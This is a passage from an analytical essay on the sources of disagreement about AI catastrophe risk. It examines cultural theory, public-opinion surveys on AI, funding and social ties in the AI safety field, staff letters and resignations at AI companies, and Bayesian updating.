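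Sjöberg's conclusion that "Cultural Theory simply is wrong" goes further than his study allows. Members of one church organisation are likely to differ less in their values than Americans in general, which would lower the correlations. But his results make it unlikely that values are the main reason some ordinary people fear a technology more than others do.

### Persons or institutions

Some cultural theorists think these surveys measured the wrong thing. Steve Rayner argued that a cultural outlook belongs to an institution, and that people adopt it while they have a role there and drop it when they leave. A woman might think like a hierarchist at her government job and like an egalitarian in her housing cooperative. In Rayner's words, people would "flit like butterflies from context to context". That would explain why a questionnaire filled in once, in one place, predicts very little.

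Kahan objects that this would leave the theory with nothing to explain. Douglas and Wildavsky wanted to understand lasting conflicts between opponents and supporters of nuclear power, and people don't switch sides when they move between work and home. Kahan proposes an experiment to settle the matter, in which researchers randomly assign people to different institutions and see whether their fears change. Polling people where they already work wouldn't settle it, because they may have chosen an institution that suited their values. He knew of nobody who had tried the experiment.

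A position between these two is possible. *Cultural Theory and Risk*, a review sympathetic to the theory, traces people's judgements to the organisations, friends and authorities in their lives, and to how strongly they feel bound to them. These ties can last for years without being a fixed part of someone's character.

### Whether the dangers are real

*Risk and Culture* argues that groups choose their dangers to suit their way of life, and its last chapter is called "Risk is a Collective Construct". Some readers took the book to mean that all dangers are equally unreal. Hacking thought that it came close to this at times, and protested that some pollution is real. Industrial chemicals do make people ill, whereas vegetables in a herder's stomach don't generally make cows ill. He also mentions a plant near London that processed liquefied gas, where a British government report had put the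 chance of an accident that killed more than 1,500 people at one in a thousand each year. That risk is enough to explain why the plant's neighbours were afraid, without a theory of sects.

Douglas and Wildavsky denied that their theory made all dangers unreal. Their starting point, that some dangers are unknown, supports them because it makes sense only if dangers exist whether or not anyone fears them. The theory is about which dangers, real or imagined, people choose to worry about, and a group can be right about a danger that is also useful to it. This answers the charge, but it means that the theory applies equally to justified and unjustified alarm. It also applies to calm, because the belief that all is well suits the people in charge.

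Douglas and Wildavsky nevertheless admitted a bias towards the center and recommended strong, adaptable central institutions that could recover from unexpected disasters. Hacking replied that their analysis would support the opposite advice equally well. If new technologies keep creating unforeseen dangers, he wrote, society may need an endless supply of alarmed groups at the border to make people notice those dangers in time.

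## Testing whether cultural values predict views of AI

Douglas and Wildavsky wrote about pollution and nuclear power. If their theory also holds for AI, preferences about hierarchy, equality and individual freedom should predict how dangerous people think AI is. Researchers have begun to test this, but most have asked about AI in general or particular uses, such as driverless cars, rather than catastrophe.

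### What a fair test needs

A test has to measure values and views of AI in the same people and then allow for other differences between them. Suppose that 30% of chatbot users and 60% of non-users think AI is dangerous, whatever their values. If 70% of egalitarians and 40% of hierarchists use chatbots, the shares who think AI is dangerous will be

egalitarians: 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 60% = 39%

hierarchists: 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 60% = 48%

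The nine-point gap disappears when we compare users with users and non-users with non-users, so it may not be an effect of values. But if egalitarian values led people to try chatbots in the first place, values did cause the gap, and the comparison hides their effect. Something similar may have happened with nanotechnology, which individualists were more likely to have heard of.

It also helps to compare AI with an issue known to divide people. American surveys usually find Democrats and Republicans tens of percentage points apart on climate change, and a statistically significant effect on views of AI could be tiny by comparison. The relevant measure is the gap between groups, not how negative people are on average. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* compares averages, so its title could be true even if both parties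 felt the same about AI.

### Egalitarians who like AI

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults in spring 2021 for *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023). They adapted Kahan's questions on individualism and egalitarianism, and added scales for general risk aversion and distrust of technology. Respondents said whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether they supported its use, its careful management and its regulation by government. They answered first about AI in general and then about three of six uses, ranging from medical diagnosis to weapons.

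The researchers then compared two statistical models, both of which included age, education, income, political orientation and similar characteristics. Only one model let the four values influence these answers directly.

| Variation explained in views of AI in general | Without values | With values |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to oneself | 13% | 27% |
| Benefit to society | 11% | 26% |
| Support for its use | 46% | 47% |
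| Support for careful management | 9% | 24% |
| Support for government regulation | 8% | 20% |

(Support for use hardly changes because both models also predict it from perceived benefit. The researchers advise caution about that row for technical reasons.)

An increase of around 15 points is far more than the roughly 5% that values explained in older surveys of risk. But all four scales together produced it, and one of them comes close to measuring views of AI directly, since someone who agrees with "I am worried about where all this technology is leading" may well have AI in mind. Individualism and egalitarianism therefore account for at most 15 points, and probably much less.

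The directions of the effects are a bigger problem for cultural theory. Individualists tended to support AI, as the theory predicts, and people who distrusted technology tended not to. But egalitarians, who have usually been warier than others of new technologies, also tended to support it, as did people with a general aversion to risk. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have hoped automated decisions would weaken unfair hierarchies, at a time when AI developers were increasingly worried that their systems were biased.

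A more mundane explanation is that some people agree with any survey statement. Kahan's questions include statements worded in opposite directions, but these gave unreliable results in pilot surveys, so the final survey kept only statements for which agreement meant more individualism or more egalitarianism. A person who agreed with everything would score high on both and might also approve of AI. Leaving out inattentive respondents changed how the two values were related to each other but made little difference to the main results, so careless agreement is unlikely to fully explain them.

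Support also depended on what the AI was used for. Conservatives were less supportive of AI in general than liberals were, but more supportive of AI that predicts crime or controls weapons. Asking only about AI in general hides these differences. More egalitarian members of the public were more supportive of AI weapons, while in a separate sample of computing students, the more egalitarian were less supportive. The students may have heard more of the campaign against these weapons, whereas the public sample had just read that the weapons could keep soldiers out of danger. In the nanotechnology experiment, too, the views of people with different values diverged only after they had read about the risks and benefits.

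### Conservatism and the uses that matter

Political conservatism overlaps with a preference for hierarchy, and some psychologists think conservatives react more strongly to threats. In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) ran five studies to test whether conservatives are also warier of AI. Nearly all their questions were about particular uses of AI.

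In the first study, 400 people recruited online rated their social conservatism, how risky it would be to rely on AI, and how comfortable they would feel doing so. The table gives the effect of conservatism after allowing for age, sex, education and income. For instance, −0.19 means that someone one standard deviation more conservative than an otherwise similar person was 0.19 standard deviations less comfortable with driverless cars.

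| | Comfort | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI that diagnoses disease | −0.13 | 0.14 |
| AI that drives cars | −0.19 | 0.22 |
| AI in general | −0.15 | 0.08 (not significant) |

Conservatism by itself explained 1% to 4% of the variation in comfort. Sex was a better predictor, since women were about ten points less comfortable than men on a 100-point scale.

Everyone in this study had first read that AI might become more intelligent than humans, develop its own goals and hurt people. That brings it closer to the dispute over catastrophe than the other studies, yet conservatives did not rate AI in general as significantly riskier than liberals did. (A sample of 400 could easily miss an effect as small as 0.08.)

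Castelo and Ward suspect that "AI in general" makes people think of trivial uses as well as dangerous ones, so they asked 417 people how far they would trust AI with 27 tasks. More conservative people trusted AI slightly less with consequential tasks, such as flying a plane, but not with trivial ones, such as evaluating jokes. The coefficient for consequential tasks was only −0.04, which corresponds to less than 0.2% of the variation. The analysis also appears to treat one person's 27 answers as if they came from 27 people, which would make a small effect look more certain than it is. The third study found a clearer contrast, with conservatism predicting a higher perceived risk for AI that drives a car (0.27) but not for AI that recommends music (0.04).

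By this logic, conservatives should be especially afraid of extinction, since nothing could be more consequential. These studies didn't test that in either their tasks or their questions.

The last two studies tried to change people's minds with arguments suited to their values, which comes closer to testing whether values have any causal influence. In the first, one argument for using AI in healthcare promised fairer access to treatment. Another appealed to purity by promising fewer diseased and infected people, because earlier research had found that such appeals can persuade conservatives. The 54 conservatives in the sample supported AI about equally after either argument, while liberals were less supportive after the one about purity. The final study gave 188 conservatives either an argument about purity, tradition and patriotism or one about fairness and care. Their average support was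 6.23 after the first argument and 6.26 after the second.

These failures don't show that values are irrelevant. Two hundred words may be too few to change anyone's attitude, and Castelo and Ward varied the argument but not the speaker. In Kahan's vaccine experiment, the result depended on whether an expert seemed to share the reader's values. If people follow those they trust, an unattributed conservative argument may have little effect.

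### Belief in science and technology

People's general views of science and technology seem to predict their views of AI better than their politics does. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, experience, and innovation*, asked a large sample of American adults how concerned they were about specific possible effects of AI. Concern was related to sex, whether people had used a chatbot, how much they trusted science, and whether they preferred unrestricted innovation or the precautionary principle, which says roughly that people should hold back a possibly harmful technology before anyone has proved the harm. A preference for precaution is partly a view about who bears the burden of proof, so a person can hold it while thinking catastrophe is very unlikely.

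*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, used a much larger survey. The World Values Survey asked 40,960 people in 24 countries, including the United States, whether AI was good or bad for humanity. That question is closer to the stakes of the AI debate than one about driverless cars, but someone can think AI is good for humanity on the whole and still give it a 5% chance of ending humanity.

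The researchers sorted people into eleven groups by their values and social position, without using their views of AI, and then compared those views. The share who called AI good ranged from 49.1% in a group of religious traditionalists to 62.2% in a group of secular individualists, though three other religious groups were above 60%. Membership of a group accounted for 0.70% of the variation between individuals. Among people who gave an opinion, 57.4% were favourable, so the variance of their answers was

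0.574 × 0.426 ≈ 0.245

and 0.70% of that is about 0.0017. The square root is 0.041, so a typical group was only about four percentage points from the average. Every group contained large numbers of people on both sides.

Sorting people into groups discards much of the information in a survey. Flanders and Nungsari instead used individual answers in their model. Given one person who thought AI was good and one who thought it was bad, the model could tell which was which about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most useful predictor was whether people thought science and technology make the world better or worse. In the ten-country group that includes the United States, people who were one standard deviation more optimistic about science were about 14 percentage points more likely to call AI good, after allowing for their other values. The researchers found no clear link in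 the group of Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, even though AI was more popular there.

The belief that technology improves the world is closer to a background assumption than to a cultural worldview. The same is true of much of the distrust of technology that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured. People may have picked up these beliefs from their families or politics, so a social explanation remains possible. But the surveys offer more evidence that people judge AI by their assumptions about technology than that they judge it by the kind of society they want.

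### Whether the parties are dividing

Values could come to matter more if the parties took opposite sides on AI, because voters would then learn which view people like them held. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of such a split in the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of October 2025 and concluded that AI was not a polarised issue. The survey questions were about risks and benefits to society in general. The table gives the shares of respondents who chose one of the top two of five answers.

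| | AI is highly risky for society | AI is highly beneficial for society |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 48.7% | 27.1% |
| Independents | 49.5% | 20.0% |
| Republicans | 47.0% | 29.0% |
| Aged 18–25 | 57.4% | 23.6% |
| Aged 65 and over | 44.1% | 20.0% |
| Low regard for science | 52.9% | 18.0% |
| Moderate regard for science | 44.4% | 22.1% |
| High regard for science | 48.4% | 36.6% |

The shares of Democrats and Republicans who called AI highly risky differed by less than two points, so party explains less than 0.1% of the variation in that answer. Age made a difference of 13 points. These figures also don't support the idea that conservatives are more alarmed when the stakes are higher.

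People with a high regard for science trusted it, deferred to scientists and thought it benefited society. They were twice as likely as people with a low regard for science to see large benefits in AI, but only slightly less likely to see large risks. People with a moderate regard for science saw the least risk. Regard for science may therefore be a much better predictor of whether people think AI is good overall than of whether they think it is dangerous.

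The parties differed more over federal funding for AI research, which 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans supported, than over industry funding, which 57% and 53% supported. Part of the disagreement over federal funding may therefore be about government spending rather than AI. In 2021, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues likewise found that conservatives saw less benefit in AI than liberals did but were also less willing to let the government regulate it. The parties could disagree about remedies even if they agree about the danger.

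Another survey, which asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians about AI's effects on workers and consumers, gives more reason to expect a split. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a preprint by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues, reports that respondents who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt, and that beliefs about AI divided voters along existing party lines. In *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) writes that the researchers worry politicians could easily exploit these divisions.

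The two surveys' results are compatible because one covered the overall risk to society and the other covered who would win and lose economically, the sort of question parties already fight over. The economic survey also took place two years earlier, in November 2023, and included Canadians. Neither survey covered extinction, and people who agree that AI will take jobs may still disagree about whether it will kill anyone.

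Even the economic beliefs only partly match party lines. Magistro (2026) reports in *Mapping the Mindsets* that people who expected AI to replace workers were more likely to support restrictions on immigration, taxes on automation and heavy regulation of AI. In the United States, restricting immigration is mostly a Republican cause, while taxing automation appeals more to the left. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues compare AI with globalisation, which also promised lower prices and threatened jobs. Free trade drew opposition from both left and right, and AI may too.

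In 2026, Bannon and Sanders both demanded restrictions on AI, and Trump's own coalition split over it. Saunders's blog post *AIPolitics 18* argues that the main line between the parties now separates cosmopolitans from populists, and that education best predicts which side someone is on. Sanders's supporters are populists who stayed with the Democrats. In Saunders's view, AI cuts across the divide between cosmopolitans and populists.

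Cultural theory can explain some of the Republican split. A person who values order and tradition may fear what AI will do to families and faith, while a believer in free markets may fear regulation more. These two usually agree on climate change and guns, which is why Kahan could treat hierarchical individualists as a single group with predictable views. If they disagree about AI, values will predict opinions about it less well than opinions about those older issues. But the evidence for this split comes mainly from politicians and commentators. Ordinary Republicans may be divided for other reasons, such as age or occupation.

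Asking the same questions repeatedly would tell us more. Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes a project in which Magistro will survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months. This could show whether the parties' views on AI and jobs are diverging. A similar series of surveys about AI catastrophe would bear more directly on the dispute between the concerned and the sceptics.

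### From the public to the experts

Preferences about hierarchy, equality and politics probably explain a few per cent of the differences in the public's views of AI, and possibly less of the differences in views of its dangers. Distrust of technology explains more, partly because questions about that distrust already measure some of people's feelings about AI.

We can learn little about the experts from these figures. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' expert sample was 425 computing students finishing a master's-level course in AI, only 12% of whom worked directly in the field. They were less individualistic, more egalitarian and less distrustful of technology than the public, and they rated AI's benefit to society 0.8 points higher on a five-point scale. Different values may help explain that gap, but they can't explain a disagreement between researchers who have the same values, and many of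 the concerned and the sceptics are highly educated people who like technology.

But values could also matter more among experts than among the public. Flanders and Nungsari cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that ordinary citizens' opinions are less consistent with one another than those of political elites. People who have argued about AI for ten years have had time to connect it with their views on markets, government and equality, which someone answering a five-minute survey may never have done. The students' response to AI weapons was the opposite of the public's, a small hint that knowledge changes what a value implies. Researchers could test this by giving Kahan's questions to people like the 22 participants in the 2023 project and seeing whether the answers predict their estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

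## Tracing training, money and social circles

Two machine-learning researchers with the same values may have different colleagues, friends and employers. To find out whether a belief depends on a person's social position, researchers would have to record what people believed before they joined a group, who pays them, whose judgement they trust, and whether they change their minds when the people they trust do.

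### How a group comes to agree

Members of a group may agree because people who already held the opinion joined it (a selection effect), because they learn from one another, or because they conform to avoid losing friends, respect or a job. A single survey can't separate these causes.

Repeated surveys can better separate selection from changes that happen after people join a field. Suppose people about to start work in AI safety put the chance of catastrophe at 15% on average, and similar people who choose other work put it at 3%. Two years later, the first group's average is 20% and the second group's is still 3%. Twelve points of the 17-point gap were there at the start and come from selection. The other five appeared after people joined, through learning or conformity, and researchers would need to ask further questions to tell how much came from each.

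| | Selection | Learning | Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief on joining | Already agrees | May disagree | May disagree |
| Public and anonymous answers | The same | The same | More agreement in public |
| After moving to a group with other views | Keeps the belief | Keeps it unless new evidence turns up | Drifts towards the new group |

These signs are imperfect. Someone who conforms for long enough may come to believe what she says, and then her anonymous answers will match her public ones. Checking whether people change their minds when their peers do is not decisive either. In the 2023 project, each group expected to learn a lot from a change of mind among people like its own members, which both learning and conformity would predict.

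*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews with people in the field, tried to avoid deference by asking them to answer from their own model of the world and ignore what others thought. This removes conscious deference, but few people can say which parts of their model came from colleagues. It might help to ask for two estimates, one from a person's own reasoning and one that also considers colleagues' opinions. The difference would show how much weight the person gives those opinions.

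### The road into AI safety

People worried about advanced AI have built a research field around that worry. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how. It opens with an imagined computer science student who is interested in the ethics of her work. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online forums and takes a job building language models, hoping to make them safer. All three causes could be at work in her career. She went looking for like-minded people, she learned arguments from the book, and her friendships and job now depend on a community that has a view on AI risk.

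Ahmed and colleagues think this community maintains itself through forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They deliberately said little about other groups, such as the AI ethics camp, so their account can't show that concerned researchers recruit or influence one another more than other researchers do.

Money helped the field grow. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave large sums to the field, and then his exchange went bankrupt and the fund closed. If its grants had been propping up people's beliefs, some of those beliefs should have gone too, yet Ahmed and colleagues found the community still going strong. This is a weak test, because other donors remained. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, has given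 more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with transformative AI. (Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which criticises the field at length, so grants don't always buy agreement.)

Personal ties, as well as grants, connect people in the field. Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre from which METR grew, is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. TPR reports that Holden Karnofsky, who founded Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of the company and the sister of its chief executive. With ties this close, a researcher who came to doubt the danger might risk her grant, her next job and her friendships at once. The closeness also makes learning easier, since people who trust each other share unfinished work.

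Either way, the number of people who agree overstates how much independent judgement stands behind them. If the errors in any two people's estimates have a correlation of ρ, the average of n estimates is about as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 people and a correlation of only 0.2, this comes to 4.8. The calculation applies equally to the superforecasters, another close-knit group.

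### Those who leave

The forecaster Nuño Sempere argued in 2023 that people who reject the case for AI risk tend to leave, which makes the remaining experts look unanimous. In a made-up example, a thousand people study the case carefully, and 200 find it convincing. A quarter of those 200 go to work in AI safety, along with 1% of the other 800, so the field has 50 believers and 8 doubters. If half the doubters later leave, 93% of the experts will agree with an argument that convinced only 20% of the people who studied it, even though nobody has conformed or reasoned badly.

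Employers can strengthen the effect on purpose. In *casebash's Shortform*, the forum user casebash argued that groups trying to make AI go well should be more careful about whom they hire, after three people left one organisation for work that seemed likely to speed AI up. Such screening is a reasonable way to protect a group's mission, but it makes agreement among the staff less informative to outsiders.

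The usual reply is that every research field selects people who believe in its importance. Hardly anyone who thinks malaria is harmless becomes a malaria researcher, and malaria is still dangerous. Selection is indeed no sign of error, but outsiders don't have to rely on the agreement of malaria researchers, because hospitals and governments count the deaths. Nobody can count deaths from a future AI catastrophe, so outsiders rely much more on expert opinion, which selection distorts.

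A better sample would include people who studied the argument and then went on to do something else. The AI Impacts surveys are a little better because they sample conference authors regardless of their views on the danger, but many of these researchers have never studied the case for catastrophe.

### The sceptics' circles

Selection can work in the other direction in universities. David Krueger, an AI professor, told Transformer that until recently most academics considered alignment research "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared the attitude to suspicion of somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion". A doctoral student who found the case for alignment research convincing therefore had a reason to leave for a non-profit or a company. Each departure would make opinion in the department look a little calmer, just as opinion in AI safety looks more alarmed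 when doubters leave.

That pressure has weakened. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic", and applications to MATS, a programme that trains newcomers to AI safety, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Academics may now have reasons to move into safety research. One popular branch is mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of AI models. In 2024, Saphra and a colleague joked that researchers were taking it up because there was free pizza, students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund.

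Reading and publishing habits also keep the circles apart. Krueger once listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. Much of their work appears on forums that academics have little professional reason to read.

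In *AI going rogue?*, the academic critics Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. A considerable share tied the loss of control to machines becoming conscious or self-aware. The argument the concerned made in the 2023 project requires only great ability and unintended goals, not consciousness. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, but they chose indexed journals as a mark of quality. They also note that academics need to publish in such journals to be hired and funded. A scholar who follows these incentives may end up rejecting a weaker argument than the one the concerned make.

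Distance can make it harder to tell who holds which view, as well as what their arguments are. Bareis and colleagues accuse influential Silicon Valley figures of "strategic opportunism" and include Andreessen among those who helped bring existential risk into American policy, though he has called fears of existential risk overblown.

Inside the companies, money is a more obvious influence. The median technical salary at OpenAI is about five times the average stipend of a doctoral student in computer science, and staff also own shares. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's promise than for claims about its downsides. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue more broadly that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer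 science publications can say. This kind of pressure affects what people publish but may not change what they privately believe. Other researchers learn from what they read, though, so even those who never face the pressure can come to believe AI is safer than its developers think it is.

Investors have the most obvious interest in a low estimate of AI's risks. TPR reports that Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded a political fund that campaigns against supporters of AI regulation. But they may have invested in AI because of what they already believed, rather than coming to believe it because they had invested.

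### Three stories about AI

A group may share a story about AI, with villains, heroes and a remedy, and this could hold its members together better than a probability would. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared one manifesto from each of three groups, represented by texts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which belongs to the AI ethics camp.

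| Text | What goes wrong | Remedy | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, *The Problem* | Superintelligent AI disempowers or kills everyone | A global "off switch" for its development | Governments, acting together |
| Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Fear and regulation bring stagnation | Faster growth through free markets | Entrepreneurs and engineers |
| DAIR, *Research Philosophy* | AI deepens existing inequalities | Research led by communities, and refusal to build harmful systems | Marginalised people and their allies |

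In each story, people the writers know or admire play an important part. Andreessen, an investor, treats builders as the main agents of progress and dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists". DAIR, a research institute that works with communities, wants communities to help design research and be paid for it. This is roughly what we would expect if social position shaped belief.

However, the study can't show that it does. Oldenburg and Papyshev sorted the groups by their view of AI risk, so they were bound to find that the groups differ over risk. They used only one manifesto for each group, and manifestos simplify. They call the result a snapshot. They also left out people such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who fit none of the three groups.

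Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts treat the future as predetermined unless society adopts the group's own remedy. Such a warning isn't fatalistic, and it may be right, as when a doctor tells a patient that an infection will kill him without treatment. It matters more that each text allows for only one remedy, which makes it awkward for a member to doubt it while accepting the group's prediction.

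### What company staff signed

People sometimes support limits on AI against their own financial interest. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees with shares in AI companies signed a public letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

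This counts against the crudest version of the interest explanation, but signing may have carried little risk. The signatories didn't ask any company to slow down now, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, so their staff weren't defying their employers. Limits that bound every company could also protect the leading ones from being overtaken. However, a copy of the first day's list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows that 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names. Some presumably expected repercussions, though the list doesn't show from whom.

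It is also hard to tell from a signature how likely the signer thinks extinction is. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories disagree. In the blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes one OpenAI employee who fears a deadly race and another who opposes stopping and looks forward to "a thousand beautiful futures".

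The differences between companies tell us more. Mowshowitz passes on a rough count from the first evening:

| Employer | Signatories | Employees, according to LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI both profit if AI succeeds, so financial interest can't easily explain why Anthropic's were three times as likely to sign the letter. Selection can explain the difference, because Anthropic's reputation for caution attracts people who are already worried. Its staff may also have followed their chief executive and one another. The figure for Google is the least reliable, since the signatories include people in its cloud business while the number of employees appears to cover only DeepMind. About 96% of the staff in this table hadn't signed by that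 evening. They may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or not yet heard of the letter.

### A resignation

Jacob Coxon, who is on the first day's list, resigned from Anthropic six weeks later. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had worked there for four months and that none of his shares would have vested until he had stayed for six. Most earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and presumably kept their shares. Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which gave him a financial reason to stay quiet about the industry. His warning is therefore hard to explain by money. Attention can also be a reward, though, and his post had more than 115 million views within days.

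Such resignations, like other public statements of alarm, come mostly from people who have become more worried, so a series of them can't show whether most insiders are becoming more or less worried.

Coxon's comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic is useful because he worked at both. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Nolan (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks well. The rates of signing fit his impression. The two staffs do similar work, with similar systems and incentives, but seem to have arrived at different attitudes, which suggests that the difference comes from who joined each company and what their colleagues believed.

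### Company heads who warn of their own product

The heads of AI companies profit from AI and also warn that it could end humanity. Critics see these warnings as advertising, because they make the technology seem powerful and the company responsible. Transformer calls the practice "safety-washing" and argues that it lets leaders claim they must build dangerous technology before somebody worse does. If the warnings are advertising, they have precedents. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, traces bold claims back to the early days of AI research and attributes them partly to opportunism.

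Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, add that extinction is a convenient danger for a company to discuss, because its profits are safe if AI stays under control and won't matter if everyone is dead. Talk of biased or exploitative systems, by contrast, could soon lead to fines.

This argument leaves out the possibility that governments believe the warnings. Nolan reports that in 2026 Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model after officials judged it similarly capable. A company that uses warnings as advertising risks having its product taken off the market. It might still accept that risk if it expected regulation to hurt its smaller rivals more.

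On the other reading, the company heads mean what they say and build AI because they think it is coming anyway. Two Anthropic researchers publicly backed Coxon's claim that the company's staff believe AI could kill everyone. One of them, Samuel Marks, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If management had invented the fear to sell products, senior people should be less concerned, because they would be more likely to know that. But senior people also usually own more shares, and Marks was giving his impression, not a survey result.

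Public warnings alone aren't enough to show which reading is right, since we would expect them under either one. How executives speak and act when the warning goes against their own interests would be better evidence. Internal messages would help, if a court or regulator published them, and so would a company head's support for a binding rule that hurt his own company more than its competitors. The timing of a warning is also evidence. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had an AI company of his own, so he can't have invented the warning to sell its products.

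Share offerings may provide another test of whether AI companies' public warnings are sincere. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, which would require each to publish a prospectus listing the risks. Lawyers tend to include even remote dangers, so a paragraph on extinction would prove little. If a company left extinction out or called it negligible, that would be stronger evidence that its public warnings were insincere.

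An executive could sincerely put the chance of extinction at 10% and still be biased by self-interest in thinking that his company should be the one to build the technology. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as responsible. That theory is among the most useful beliefs in this debate to the people who hold it. Coxon also told Axios that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pressing on.

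### Following people before and after

Most of the evidence on social circles comes from people who had already chosen one. The 2023 project recruited committed opponents, Field surveyed working researchers once, and Ahmed and colleagues described a community that already existed. None of these studies followed people on both sides before and after they joined a circle.

Researchers could use competitive training programmes to test whether training makes people more worried about AI or selects people who are already worried. MATS, for example, turns away most of its applicants, and those who only just get in should closely resemble those who only just miss. Researchers could ask all applicants for an anonymous estimate of the risk from advanced AI when they apply and again two years later. If the two groups were equally worried both times, the programme would have selected worried people.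 If only those admitted had become more worried, the programme or the work that followed would have changed their views. Doctoral programmes in machine learning and teams of professional forecasters could provide the same comparison for the sceptics.

Researchers could use shares that vest on a fixed date to test whether financial interest affects how people judge AI risk. At Anthropic, a new employee's shares begin to vest after six months, so staff could give anonymous estimates of the risk in their fifth month and again in their seventh. Employees know in advance that the shares are coming, so any effect on their beliefs might be spread over the whole period. If their public statements changed suddenly but their anonymous answers did not, that would suggest that money affects their candour more than their beliefs.

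## Telling biased reasoning from different starting points

Shares and friendships may affect people's beliefs about AI by changing how they read new evidence. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people weigh evidence by how welcome its conclusion is rather than by how strong it is. The usual sign is that two people disagree more after reading the same report. But this can also happen to careful readers if they have different prior beliefs or trust the report's authors to different degrees. To tell whether either reader is biased, we need to know how much an unbiased person with the same prior beliefs and trust in the authors would have changed their mind.

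### How far an unbiased reader moves

Bayes' rule gives the answer. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% chance, for example, means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Take Ana and Ben again, who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and 0.12%. They read a report with a likelihood ratio of 3, which means that it is three times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not:

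Ana: 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and 0.75 / 1.75 ≈ 43%

Ben: 0.0012 × 3 = 0.0036, and 0.0036 / 1.0036 ≈ 0.36%

Both multiplied their odds by three, so they responded equally strongly to the report. Yet the gap between them grew from about 20 percentage points to more than 42. Further independent reports of the same strength would eventually bring them together, but only after driving them much further apart:

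| Reports read | Ana | Ben | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 |
| 1 | 43% | 0.36% | 42 |
| 4 | 95% | 9% | 86 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 98.6% | 1 |

After four reports, Ana would probably think Ben stubborn, even though his odds have risen 81-fold, as much as hers. Participants in the 2023 project changed their views only slightly, but that doesn't show bias either, since they heard little new evidence.

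### Moving in opposite directions

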